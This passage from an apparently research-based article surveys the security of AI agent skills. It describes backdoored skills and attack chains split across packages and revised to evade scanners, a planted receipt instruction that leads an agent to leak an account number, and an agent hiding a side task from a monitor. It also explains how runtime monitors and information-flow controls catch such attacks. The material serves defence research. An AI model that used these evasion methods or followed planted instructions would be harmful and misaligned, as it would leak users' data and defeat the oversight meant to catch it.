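Of the 200 chains, 138 passed when ChainGuard examined each skill alone, and 45 passed when it also considered the installed skills. This is good evidence for joint analysis, because the scanner and the chains were the same in both runs. Making a scanner stricter would also catch more attacks, but it would normally block more of the harmless workflows. Here, the share blocked rose only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

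The 22.5% figure is probably too optimistic if the attacker knows about ChainGuard. The researchers revised the chains using feedback from six scanners by other developers, but they report no test in which an attacker revised the chains against ChainGuard itself. Revision raised the average evasion rate against those six scanners, which examine one skill at a time, from 68.2% to 96.0%.

On SCR-Bench, whose skills nobody had tuned to evade scanners, the evasion rate against ChainGuard was only 1.1%. The ColluSkill chains evaded it about twenty times as often, even though they seem to have been revised to evade other scanners. An attacker who could test against ChainGuard directly would presumably succeed even more often.

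Nobody outside the team seems to have been able to repeat the test. Gandhi and colleagues found no public release of ChainGuard or the attack chains, so they evaluated their own scanner on 1,325 sets of skills from SCR-Bench. The scanner found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of the sets it flagged were risky. Its F1 score was 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for three versions of SkillsGuard, an existing scanner.

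That score may overstate the scanner's general ability. One of its seven rules looks for a skill that picks targets for another, and a second looks for a skill whose assessment another relies on. These rules closely match the three risks in SCR-Bench, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the scanner detects other kinds of attack.

A test of the scanner's parts is more informative. Fixed rules on code, text and file access found 146 of 267 risky sets. When a language model also read the skills and proposed links between them, the scanner found 99.2% of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. A final check by a model reduced false alarms to 2.4% and detection to 95.4%. Fixed rules alone missed nearly half of the risky sets, which is a serious limitation for any joint check that avoids language models.

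### Options other than blocking

A user may need both skills in a flagged pair. Li, Fu and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid having both on its list at once. For instance, it could hide the message skill while it reads receipts. This would work for users who summarise expenses and send messages as separate tasks, but not for someone who wants to send Dana the total in one step.

Gandhi and colleagues recommend replacing one of the skills, editing its instructions or code, or changing the agent's settings. For the pair that shares a folder, a small edit could make the backup skill write somewhere the debugging skill never reads. Their scanner proposes such changes and tests whether each one stops the attack and whether the user's task still works. Of its 55 proposals, most of them for flaws in single skills, 47 passed both tests.

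### From Android apps to agents

Security researchers knew long before AI agents that combining secure components can produce an insecure system. One security requirement, non-interference, is that secret inputs must not affect what an outsider can observe. In 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each meet this requirement but violate it when connected.

Android phones made the problem practical. Each app has its own permissions, but apps can send each other messages. An app with permission to read the user's contacts can pass them to an app with permission to use the internet, which can then send them out, so neither app needs both permissions.

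COVERT, which Hamid Bagheri and colleagues published in 2015, analyses apps together to find such leaks of permission. *Mobile App Privacy in Software Engineering Research* (2019), a survey, describes a related tool, SEALANT, which traces data through apps and looks for communication paths between them that an attacker could exploit. SEALANT identified such paths accurately in tests on several collections of apps. MR-Droid (2017) scaled up joint analysis by dividing the comparisons among many computers. Wang and colleagues, who modelled their own pairwise analysis on this work, report that MR-Droid covered 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs.

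The Android researchers also had to deal with many false links. Another survey, *Android Inter-App Communication Threats, Solutions, and Challenges* (2018), describes work by Damien Octeau and colleagues that estimated how likely each potential link between apps was to be real. More than 95% of the links had a probability below 1%, so an analyst could ignore most of them. KnotScryer's conditions for drawing an arrow serve the same purpose.

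Links between skills are harder to rule out than links between Android apps. An Android app declares which messages it accepts, and the operating system follows those declarations when delivering messages. An analyst can therefore compare two apps' declarations and often show that no message could pass between them. With skills, a language model delivers the messages. It can take text from any skill whose output it sees and give it to any skill that accepts text, even if neither skill's author planned for this. An outsider can even propose a new link in a sentence, as the sender of the phishing email did.

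A model may also form a link in one run and not in the next. Wang and colleagues stress that an agent's willingness to carry out a harmful combination depends on its model and on the request, whereas Android's delivery rules are fixed. In SCR-Bench's notation, a(π, h) is a probability that changes with the task and the model. A user who switches models therefore changes the risk of every path, so a verdict from the day of installation can become outdated even if the skills stay the same.

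The number of possible skill pairs is another reason to do the final check on the user's machine. The 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs, nearly 300 times as many as MR-Droid covered, and most of those pairs will never be installed on the same computer. Instead of checking every pair, a registry could list each skill's capabilities, inputs and outputs once, at upload, and the user's agent would then combine only the lists for its own skills. This would keep the amount of computation manageable, but it could only identify the paths an agent might take, since the model chooses among them while it works.

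## The case for monitoring sequences of calls

Analyzing skills jointly at installation requires predicting which of the many possible sequences will occur, with what data and in response to which request. Runtime monitoring avoids this because the agent uses two or three skills in one order on one set of files, and the monitor can record where each output goes.

A monitor can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger, because even a backdoor that stayed dormant through every test must eventually act, and the monitor can observe those actions. It can also observe the effects of instructions that a skill downloads months after its review, and of skills that come with a project folder and never pass through an installer. However, evidence appears only after the attack has begun, so the monitor must detect the attack before the call that does the damage.

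### Four calls that look harmless

Suppose the user asks the agent to post the March total for Dana in the finance channel, which an outside contractor can also read. A receipt contains a planted instruction to add the company's bank account number as a reference. The agent makes four calls.

| Call | Judged alone | Judged with the earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in the March folder | Needed for the task | Needed for the task |
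| Read the receipts | Needed for the task | Brings in suppliers' text and a private account number |
| Run the script that adds up receipts | Returns €1,240.50 | Returns everything the task needs |
| Post the total and a reference number | Short message to an approved channel | The reference is the account number from the second call |

A monitor that checks one call at a time approves all four calls. A per-call policy that blocks messages to strangers doesn't help, because the user chose this channel. The evidence that the reference is an account number is in the output of the second call, not in the last call, so the monitor can use it only if it kept a record of that output.

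### How a monitor keeps state

For each call i, a stateful monitor stores a record

cᵢ = (tool, inputs, outputs, side effects)

and adds it to what it already has. If G is the accumulated record, the monitor computes

Gᵢ = update(Gᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

and bases its verdict on Gᵢ, whereas a monitor without state bases it on cᵢ alone. G is often a graph in which each call is a point. The monitor draws an arrow from one call to a later one if the later call's inputs contain something the first call produced, or if the later call reads a file that the first one wrote. Side effects have to be in the record because two skills can exchange data through a file without any of it appearing in the conversation. Before the agent posts the message, the monitor follows the arrows back from the reference number and arrives at the receipt.

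Giving a monitor a longer history to read is not enough to make it keep state. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Only a monitor that tracked suspicion as it accumulated caught the side task, which monitors that were just given more of the history missed.

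Crude statistics about a run don't help much in detecting a backdoor. Feng and colleagues counted tool calls with and without the trigger. The triggered runs made slightly more calls but stayed within the normal range for complicated queries, so a monitor has to examine what the calls passed to one another.

### Labels and the check before data leaves

Information-flow tracking turns this into a fixed rule. The tracker gives each piece of data two labels when it enters the run. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines data x and y, the result gets the stricter label in both respects:

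readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and the result is trusted only if x and y both are. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

The tracker checks the labels just before a call that sends data out or changes something. If S is the set of people allowed to read the data and R is the set of people who can read the channel, the call may proceed only if

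R ⊆ S

In the example, only the user and Dana may read the receipts, so only they may read the account number. The contractor can read the finance channel but isn't one of them, so the tracker blocks the message without needing a model to judge whether it looks suspicious.

The total also came from the receipts, so it has the same label and the tracker would block the legitimate message too. Somebody has to write an exception, for example one that releases a sum of money but no other text. Every exception could leak data, but the agent is less useful without them.

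### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, splits the work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request, but never the outside data, and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts what the plan needs from the outside data. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

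For the March total, the plan might be to read the receipts, run the adding script and post the result. The planted sentence can't add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the plan never received it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create a new one.

The sentence can still corrupt a value. If the plan has the quarantined model extract the total, that model might return the account number instead, and the program would post it. CaMeL needs its tags and policies to catch this, and someone has to write the policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL without any policies, partly because choosing them would have meant picking arbitrarily among many possibilities.

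### FIDES: hiding what the planner doesn't need

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop, where the model chooses one call, receives the result and then chooses the next. With simple tracking in this loop, the whole conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads one untrusted receipt, and the policy then forbids any further call with serious consequences.

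FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a later call, and FIDES fills in the contents when the call runs. The conversation stays trusted because the model hasn't read the text. If the task needs a summary, a second model without tools reads the variable and writes its answer to a new variable.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the data to choose the next step. FIDES can then limit the form of the answer. A yes or no to "Is there a meeting request in these emails?" carries at most one bit, too little to contain an instruction. The label records this limit, so a policy can let the agent act on a yes or no but not on free text from the same source.

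Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. When policy checks were added, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers reviewed them and judged that none had succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

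| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cuts average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Current models are much stronger than either, so the loss today may well be smaller. But a better model won't remove the failures in which the policy was applied correctly.

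*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Tracking can also slow an agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the added running time of existing methods as substantial, which limits their use in agents that must respond quickly.

### Successors in 2026

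CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so a plan can run for a long time before its last step fails. Its policies also have no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as "close every ticket you open before you finish". CaMeLoT adds a check before the first call. It turns the plan into a diagram of every state the program could pass through, marks each state with the tools called so far and the origin of each value, and gives the diagram to a model checker, a program that searches all paths for a violation. One of its rules is

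AG(send message ⇒ recipient trusted)

where AG means "on every path, at every step". A plan that took Dana's address from a message in a public channel would break this rule, because an outsider could have written that message. The checker returns the path that violates the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. Loops force the checker to consider runs that could never happen, so it may reject safe plans. It also leaves checks that depend on actual values or lists of readers until the plan runs.

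Garby and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that secrets can leak without anyone copying them. If an agent messages Dana only when spending exceeds a limit, anyone who can see whether it sent a message learns something about the spending. FIDES deliberately does not track these indirect leaks, because blocking them all would prevent most useful work. CaMeL tries to track them, but Garby and colleagues found cases it misses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* had already warned in 2025 that features of Python make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

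LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. Every program in the language satisfies a form of non-interference, including programs that a model writes while running, and a proof-checking system verified the proof. Whether a program finishes can still leak information. An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This is encouraging, but banking is only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

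### Skills as trusted instructions

All these results come from attacks hidden in data, such as an email or a web page. FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planner relies on similar material. A backdoored skill violates that assumption because its description is in the system prompt and the agent is supposed to follow its SKILL.md file.

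If the tracker labels SKILL.md as trusted, a hostile author can write the agent's plan. Labeling it untrusted makes the skill nearly unusable, because the tracker would block most consequential calls once the agent followed the file's instructions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks resemble using a skill, in that the agent must read a file and do what it says. In tests, FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions.

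Confidentiality labels are more reliable. Costa and colleagues note that a rule about readers doesn't prevent an attacker from influencing a call, but it does prevent the call from sending data to anyone outside the data's list of readers. This should remain true when the instructions come from a malicious skill, provided the tracker records what the skill's code has read. The rule would stop a skill from sending receipts to an outsider, but not from deleting them or changing the account on an invoice.

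### Monitors that read the trace

A language model can also read the trace and judge whether the agent is doing something harmful. This requires no labels or policies about who may read the data, and it covers deletion and fraud as well as leaks, but the model can be wrong.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and others proposed lightweight sequential monitors for decomposed tasks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The monitor rereads the growing conversation and estimates the chance that it serves a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues retested this idea on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. They added 2,828 traces in which a tool's output contained a planted instruction. The agent followed that instruction in about two thirds of these traces.

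They also measured whether the first warning came in time. The useful period starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the call that achieves the attacker's goal. In one trace, the agent decides at message 25 to send a phishing email and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so a first warning at message 25 is timely and one at message 71 is too late.

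The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The detection and timing columns each use the threshold that gave the best result.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks detected | Timely warning | Injections detected | Timely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole trace, overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over the limit | – |
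| Users' and tools' messages, chance of a harmful goal (2025 prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% | Over the limit | – |
| Whole trace, agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Selected quotes from the trace | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Giving the monitor the whole trace raised detection of split tasks from 78% to about 95%. Changing what the monitor evaluated mattered even more. Two of the monitors that worked well on split tasks couldn't catch injections without flagging at least 63% of harmless runs. They evaluated the content of the conversation, which contains the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeys it. Having the monitor evaluate the agent's latest action, given everything before it, solved most of this problem.

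Almost all the mistimed warnings on split tasks came too early. An early warning is much better than a late one for preventing theft, though some of these warnings were about preparation that did no harm. In most tests, monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of runs in which the agent refused the harmful request at the first opportunity.

A monitor limited to one message did surprisingly well, which complicates the claim that single-call checks approve every step. Each message usually included some of the agent's reasoning, and many split tasks contained a step that was suspicious by itself, such as writing a phishing email. The expense example has no such step. With a backdoored skill, the agent's messages may be less revealing because the agent believes it is running an ordinary script. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably higher than a monitor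 would achieve against such a skill. One model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools' output. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark don't establish resistance to an attacker trying to evade the monitor.

### What code does inside a process

A monitor that sees only tool calls would, like Progent, miss an upload made from inside the expense skill's script. The log would show only that the agent ran the script and that the script returned €1,240.50.

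Information-flow tracking has the same blind spot. FIDES labels a tool's result based on the tool's inputs and everything the tool might read. That works for an email tool whose developer has listed what it reads and writes. But a skill's script can open any file the system allows, and the skill's author may not describe the script honestly. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) suggests that when only one coarse call to a skill is visible, an administrator can label the whole skill conservatively. The administrator would then have to assume that the expense skill's output contains everything the skill could have read, which again makes the honest total hard to send.

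More precise labels require operating system records, like those SkillDetonate uses when it tests a skill before installation. A monitor on the user's machine could match these records to the tool call that started each process, which would show the upload as a side effect of the adding script. To prevent the upload, the monitor would have to check the connection before allowing it, as a sandbox does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* likewise treats sandboxing and CaMeL as complements.

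Even ordinary logs can be incomplete or misleading. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (Gao, 2026) compares what several coding agents record about their use of skills. One kind of record showed no skill runs. Another showed complete runs but no failures, and a third showed apparent failures in every session, including clean ones. A company that uses several agents can't assume the same monitor will work equally well on all of them.

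### When a model rewrites the data

A file is easy to label, but the label is hard to carry over when an agent rewords the contents. A tracker can match the digits of an account number that the agent copies into a message, but it may find no matching text if the agent translates or paraphrases a confidential memo. FIDES gives a model's answer the labels of everything the model read. Paraphrasing therefore never removes a label, but the method also restricts many answers that contain nothing private.

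NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, looks for evidence that the data reached the call. It first searches for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared text, then for similar meaning, and finally for similarity to individual passages of a long document. If it finds nothing, a language model compares the original history with a version in which neutral text replaces the source, and judges whether the agent would still have made the same call. This test covers cases where a web page persuades the agent to send data to a new address without any of the page's text appearing in the message.

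Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. It found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while a version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because it is meant to block risky paths, not prove that data travelled along them. FIDES also reported nothing in four frameworks, which may point to a problem with the set-up. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves, and on an existing benchmark, InjecAgent, the two systems scored almost the same.

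Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved data whose meaning had become faint after repeated rewriting or storage in the agent's memory. Memory is a problem for any tracker that discards its labels when a session ends. If the agent saves a note about the receipts on Monday and uses it on Thursday, the tracker can connect the two sessions only if it saved the label with the note, as NeuroTaint does. However, NeuroTaint examines traces after the run, so it can help an administrator explain a leak and find others, but it can't take back a message the agent has already sent.

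### Runs too long to read

Most of these tests used short runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans average 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and have about ten times as many branches because the planner must prepare for many things that might appear on the screen.

Agents that work for hours can make hundreds of calls. If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the trace, 500 calls produce a million tokens, which is more than many models can read at once. The cost also grows faster than the run. A monitor that rereads the whole trace after each of n calls, at m tokens per call, reads a total of

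m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, or about 250 million in this example.

Reading only the most recent calls takes less compute, but an attacker can wait until the important call is out of view. A summary may omit a detail that matters later, such as the account number in a receipt. Selecting quotes is more promising. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that did this performed about as well as those that read everything, though it still had to search the full history to find the quotes. A graph of labels grows more slowly than the text and can preserve a connection between the second call and the five-hundredth, as long as the tracker attached the right label at the start.

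## Can checks on single skills find logic spread across several?

A company could use all five defences together, but their supporters disagree about which ones it needs. One disagreement is over scanning. Cisco expects scanners to catch more as the models behind them improve, and it is reasonable to hope they will eventually detect harmful logic that an attacker has spread over several skills. Critics, including Zeng and colleagues, think this hope is misplaced because scanners inspect one skill at a time, while harm can arise from what several skills do together.

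### Why a better scanner may not help

Let D(s) be a scanner's verdict on a skill s, with 1 for a block and 0 for a pass. Let W = (s₁, …, s_k) be a workflow that uses k skills, R(W) the risk of running it, and τ the highest acceptable risk. The critics point out that nothing rules out

D(s₁) = D(s₂) = … = D(s_k) = 0 and R(W) > τ

The critics claim that no D can avoid this problem, however good it is. This is easy to show for honest skills. The message skill should pass on a computer with no other skill that can reach private data, but it should get at least a warning on one that also has the expense skill. D depends only on the package, so the scanner returns the same answer on both computers. Passing the skill misses the danger on the second computer, and blocking it is a false alarm on the first. A smarter model can't fix this because the package doesn't contain the information it would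 need.

The answer is less clear for attacks deliberately split across skills. The attacker has to write each part to fit the others, which may leave traces, such as a step that the skill's stated purpose doesn't quite explain. A good enough scanner might notice these traces without seeing the other parts. Experiments are needed to test this, and some evidence already favors scanning.

### Spera's three capabilities

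A theorem by Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the critics' claim a general form. The theorem concerns capabilities and rules for combining them. A rule (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S also gains those in T. Because a rule can require several capabilities at once, Spera represents the rules as a hypergraph, a graph in which one arrow can start from several points. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

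cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

Two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the smallest example needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the running example, let r be reading the receipts, m sending messages, and x leaking an account number. The rule is ({r, m}, {x}), and x is forbidden. The expense skill supplies r and the message skill supplies m, so

cl({r}) = {r}
cl({m}) = {m}
cl({r, m}) = {r, m, x}

The two skills are each safe alone but unsafe together. Spera shows that this happens only because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required just one, anything the agent could reach with both skills would already be reachable with one of them, so combining safe skills would always be safe.

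Checking skills in pairs isn't always enough either. Suppose the message skill could send only images, and a third skill turned text into images. The leak would require all three skills, so each pair would pass. Wang and colleagues could rely on pairs only because of the combinations they chose to forbid.

Spera also gives a test for any number of skills. It uses a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that would become safe if they lost any one capability. A group of individually safe skills with capability sets A₁, …, A_n is unsafe exactly when some set B on the list satisfies

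B ⊆ A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_n

This is the capability-union rule with a systematic way to decide which combinations to forbid. Spera describes deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set as computationally hard, but this seems to be a mistake. A program can compute the set's closure, then recompute it with each capability removed in turn, and each computation is fast. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

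Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians knew of similar failures in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine privileges for decades. The theorem takes the rules as given, but isolating skills can change those rules. If separate sandboxes and a mediator kept account numbers away from the message skill, the rule ({r, m}, {x}) would no longer hold, and the two skills would be safe together. The result therefore limits what separate checks can establish, but it does not weaken the case for isolating skills.

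### McCullough's result and the role of feedback

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) gives an older proof about information instead of capabilities. It shows that two systems can each satisfy non-interference, meaning that outsiders learn nothing about secret inputs, and still violate it when connected.

Suppose systems A and B each receive secret messages and send a random number of their own. At the end of the day, each publishes whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. On its own, neither system reveals anything about the messages it received, because the random number it sent could have made the total odd or even regardless of how many it received.

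Now suppose that A and B send all their messages to each other, and that A also receives messages from outside. If three messages arrive from outside and the two systems exchange four, A publishes "odd" (seven messages) and B publishes "even" (four). Both counts include the same four messages, so an observer can infer from the mismatch that an odd number arrived from outside, and therefore at least one. An inspector who examined either system separately would find nothing wrong.

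This kind of failure is avoidable. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference still holds when systems are combined without feedback, meaning that nothing one system sends can come back through the other and influence it. They also gave a method for safely connecting systems with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several related security requirements and found that most still hold when data flows in one direction, but that feedback can break many of them.

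Feedback between skills is normal for an agent. It can read what the expense skill returns, use the message skill, read the reply and then send the expense skill a new request. Results that hold for one-way connections are therefore of limited help unless a developer forces the skills into a fixed order.

Some strict requirements still hold under feedback. McLean found that separability does. It requires, roughly, that secret and public activity be completely independent of each other. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes another such requirement, restrictiveness. If several systems each satisfy it, the system formed by connecting them does too.

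Checks on single skills can guarantee that a whole set is safe if the requirement on each skill is strict enough. For example, if a registry accepted only skills that can't send data anywhere, no combination of those skills could send out a receipt. But the registry would have to reject the message skill and every other skill that posts, emails or uploads anything.

*The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (Tinto, 1992), a report for the US National Computer Security Center, takes a less drastic approach. It recommends starting with a security policy for the whole system and deriving each component's specification from it. Evaluators can then check each component separately, provided they confirm at the end that the components together enforce the policy. Tinto did not think this could work for an arbitrary collection of parts. A company that writes all its own skills could follow this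 method, but an open registry can't because its publishers don't know which other skills a user will install.

### How common the problem is

These proofs show that individually safe skills can be harmful together, but not how often this happens with real skills. Wang and colleagues make this point about Spera's theorem, which they use only to justify studying sets of skills.

Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks included a step that required several capabilities at once. The figure doesn't measure harm, because a step can require several capabilities and still be harmless. For example, an agent planning a trip can't issue an itinerary until it has booked both the flight and the hotel.

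Estimates of how common dangerous combinations are differ enormously. Wang and colleagues found that 651 of their 1,520 ClawHub skills passed an individual check, which gave them 211,575 pairs to test. The union rule flagged 22% of those pairs. From a human review of 200 flags, they estimate that about one in 25 of all the pairs poses a real risk, although this depends on an assumption about how the flags overlap. KnotScryer's 612 chains among 13,598 skills amount to about one chain for every 150,000 pairs.

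Most of this gap probably exists because the two teams counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted pairs that a reviewer considered risky after reading the packages. KnotScryer's conditions were much stricter and probably excluded many real risks. Neither team counted attacks. The deliberately split chains that researchers have described appear to come from laboratories, so there is no good estimate of how often users encounter them.

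### Logic spread within one package

Two laboratory experiments seem to give conflicting results on how well scanners detect logic split across skills. In the first, Feng and colleagues sampled about 500 skills and used two guard models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, to classify each as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share that each model classified as safe.

| | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
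| Harmless skills | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Split backdoors | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Unsplit backdoors | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The guard models could barely distinguish the split backdoors from harmless skills. Llama Guard flagged the two at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points.

The test can't show how much of the difference came from splitting, because the split backdoors were also disguised, unlike the unsplit ones. Every part of each backdoor was also in the same package, so no evidence was hidden in another skill. Both guard models are fairly small general-purpose safety classifiers, with about eight billion parameters each. A tool built to examine skills might do much better.

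Zeng and colleagues tested six dedicated scanners on backdoors from SkillTrojan, the same attack that Feng and colleagues had used. Four scanners caught every sample, a fifth missed 2%, and SkillFortify missed them all. This is the best evidence for scanning. Better scanners mostly closed the gap left by the guard models when all the harmful logic was in one package.

However, the main text of the paper doesn't report how many harmless skills the six scanners passed. A scanner that blocked everything would also have caught every backdoor. Feng and colleagues did test harmless skills, so their results for the guard models are easier to interpret.

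The scanners may also have reacted to signs of disguise without working out what the hidden logic did. That is enough to block a skill, but it may stop working if attackers change the disguise. Feng and colleagues found that a simple pattern check flagged 78% of a backdoored skill's outputs with one disguise and 21% with another, while the attack worked equally well with both.

### Logic spread over several packages

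In the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave the same six scanners the 200 three-skill chains they also used to test ChainGuard. They counted a chain as caught if a scanner flagged any of its skills. The table compares the evasion rates with those for SkillTrojan. The team divided the "simply split" chains among three skills without planning how the parts would work together or revising them in response to the scanners.

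| Scanner | SkillTrojan, one package | Chains, simply split | Chains, planned and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SkillFortify | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Auditor | 0% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| SlowMist | 0% | 10.0% | 93.5% |
| Vetter | 0% | 19.0% | 92.0% |
| SkillSpector | 2.0% | 60.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 17.0% | 36.7% | 96.0% |

If a scanner's three verdicts on a chain were independent, each skill would have to pass almost 99% of the time to produce the 96.0% average.

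Zeng and colleagues attribute this high rate to the scanners inspecting one skill at a time. A scanner that reads a whole package can see every part of a SkillTrojan backdoor, but when it reads one skill from a chain, the other parts are in packages it hasn't opened. This is why the same scanner can catch every backdoor in the first column and almost none of the chains in the last.

But the first and last columns also differ because the researchers used feedback from these same scanners to revise the chains, but not the SkillTrojan samples. The simply split chains are a fairer comparison, and they evaded the scanners only 36.7% of the time. That is about twice SkillTrojan's average but within the range of the study's four other single-package attacks, which passed between 14.2% and 39.0% of the time.

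Ji and colleagues showed that a determined attacker can also reach a high evasion rate by disguising single skills. The 96.0% figure therefore shows that today's scanners are weak against attackers who adapt to them, but not how much of that weakness comes from examining skills one at a time.

ChainGuard provides better evidence on that point, because it missed far fewer of the same chains when it was also given the other installed skills. It still detected nearly a third of them when it checked each skill alone, so some of the individual skills contained recognisable traces.

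The missing results for harmless skills also matter here. Yang and colleagues measured a 12% false-positive rate for Cisco's scanner without a language model. At that rate, three harmless skills would all pass only about 68% of the time (0.88³), whereas every revised chain passed. If the two studies used similar settings, the scanner flagged the malicious skills less often than harmless ones. Making it stricter would then block many harmless skills before it caught the chains.

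To succeed, a chain of skills must cause the intended harm as well as pass the scanners. Zeng and colleagues ran their chains in three coding agents, and the harm occurred in 58.5% to 92.5% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In *COREDSKILL*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to 150 test cases of their own, and the attack worked in only half of them. Some chains that passed the scanners lacked operations they needed to cause harm. Passing a harmless chain isn't a scanner error, so an evasion rate that includes such chains is too high. However, Zhao and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, and their adaptation may have weakened the original.

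Their October 2026 paper also reports that composition-aware and runtime auditors missed most attacks made with the new method, and that joint auditing flagged about a quarter of harmless combinations. These results are a problem for critics of scanning too. A scanner may need to examine all the packages to detect some attacks, but it can still miss the harm when it does.

### A test that could settle the dispute

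When honest skills are dangerous only in certain combinations, a verdict based on one package can't be right on every computer, because the danger depends on what else is installed. No experiment is needed to show this. To test whether single-skill checks catch deliberately split attacks, researchers would have to separate the effect of spreading an attack across several packages from the effects of disguise and revision.

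They could start with a set of harmful functions and build each one twice, once in a single package and once spread over several. The same scanner would then examine both versions in two ways, first one skill at a time and then with all the installed skills in view. This gives four evasion rates. Let E₁ and J₁ be the rates for single-package attacks when the scanner examines skills individually and jointly, and let Eₘ and Jₘ be the same rates for attacks spread over several packages. The important quantity is

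(Eₘ − Jₘ) − (E₁ − J₁)

which measures how much more joint examination helps when the logic is in several packages. If the result were close to zero, the critics would be wrong about the unit of inspection, even if the scanner missed many attacks. Zeng and colleagues compared the two ways of examining skills only for chains, so their results don't supply all four rates.

The researchers would have to give the attacker the same number of attempts to revise each version, and have the attacker revise it against the scanner being tested, including when that scanner examines skills jointly. An attack would count only if it worked in a real agent. The researchers would also have to set the scanner to the same false-positive rate in every condition, say 1% of harmless workflows. Otherwise, they could mistake a scanner that flags more workflows of every kind for one that is better at telling attacks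 from harmless workflows.

Repeating the test with stronger models would address the defenders' main claim, which is about future scanners. If the defenders are right, Eₘ should keep falling as models improve, until joint examination adds almost nothing. If the critics are right, Eₘ should level off while Jₘ keeps falling, because even a better model can't use the other packages unless it is allowed to read them.

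## Does the risk come from the skills or from the model?

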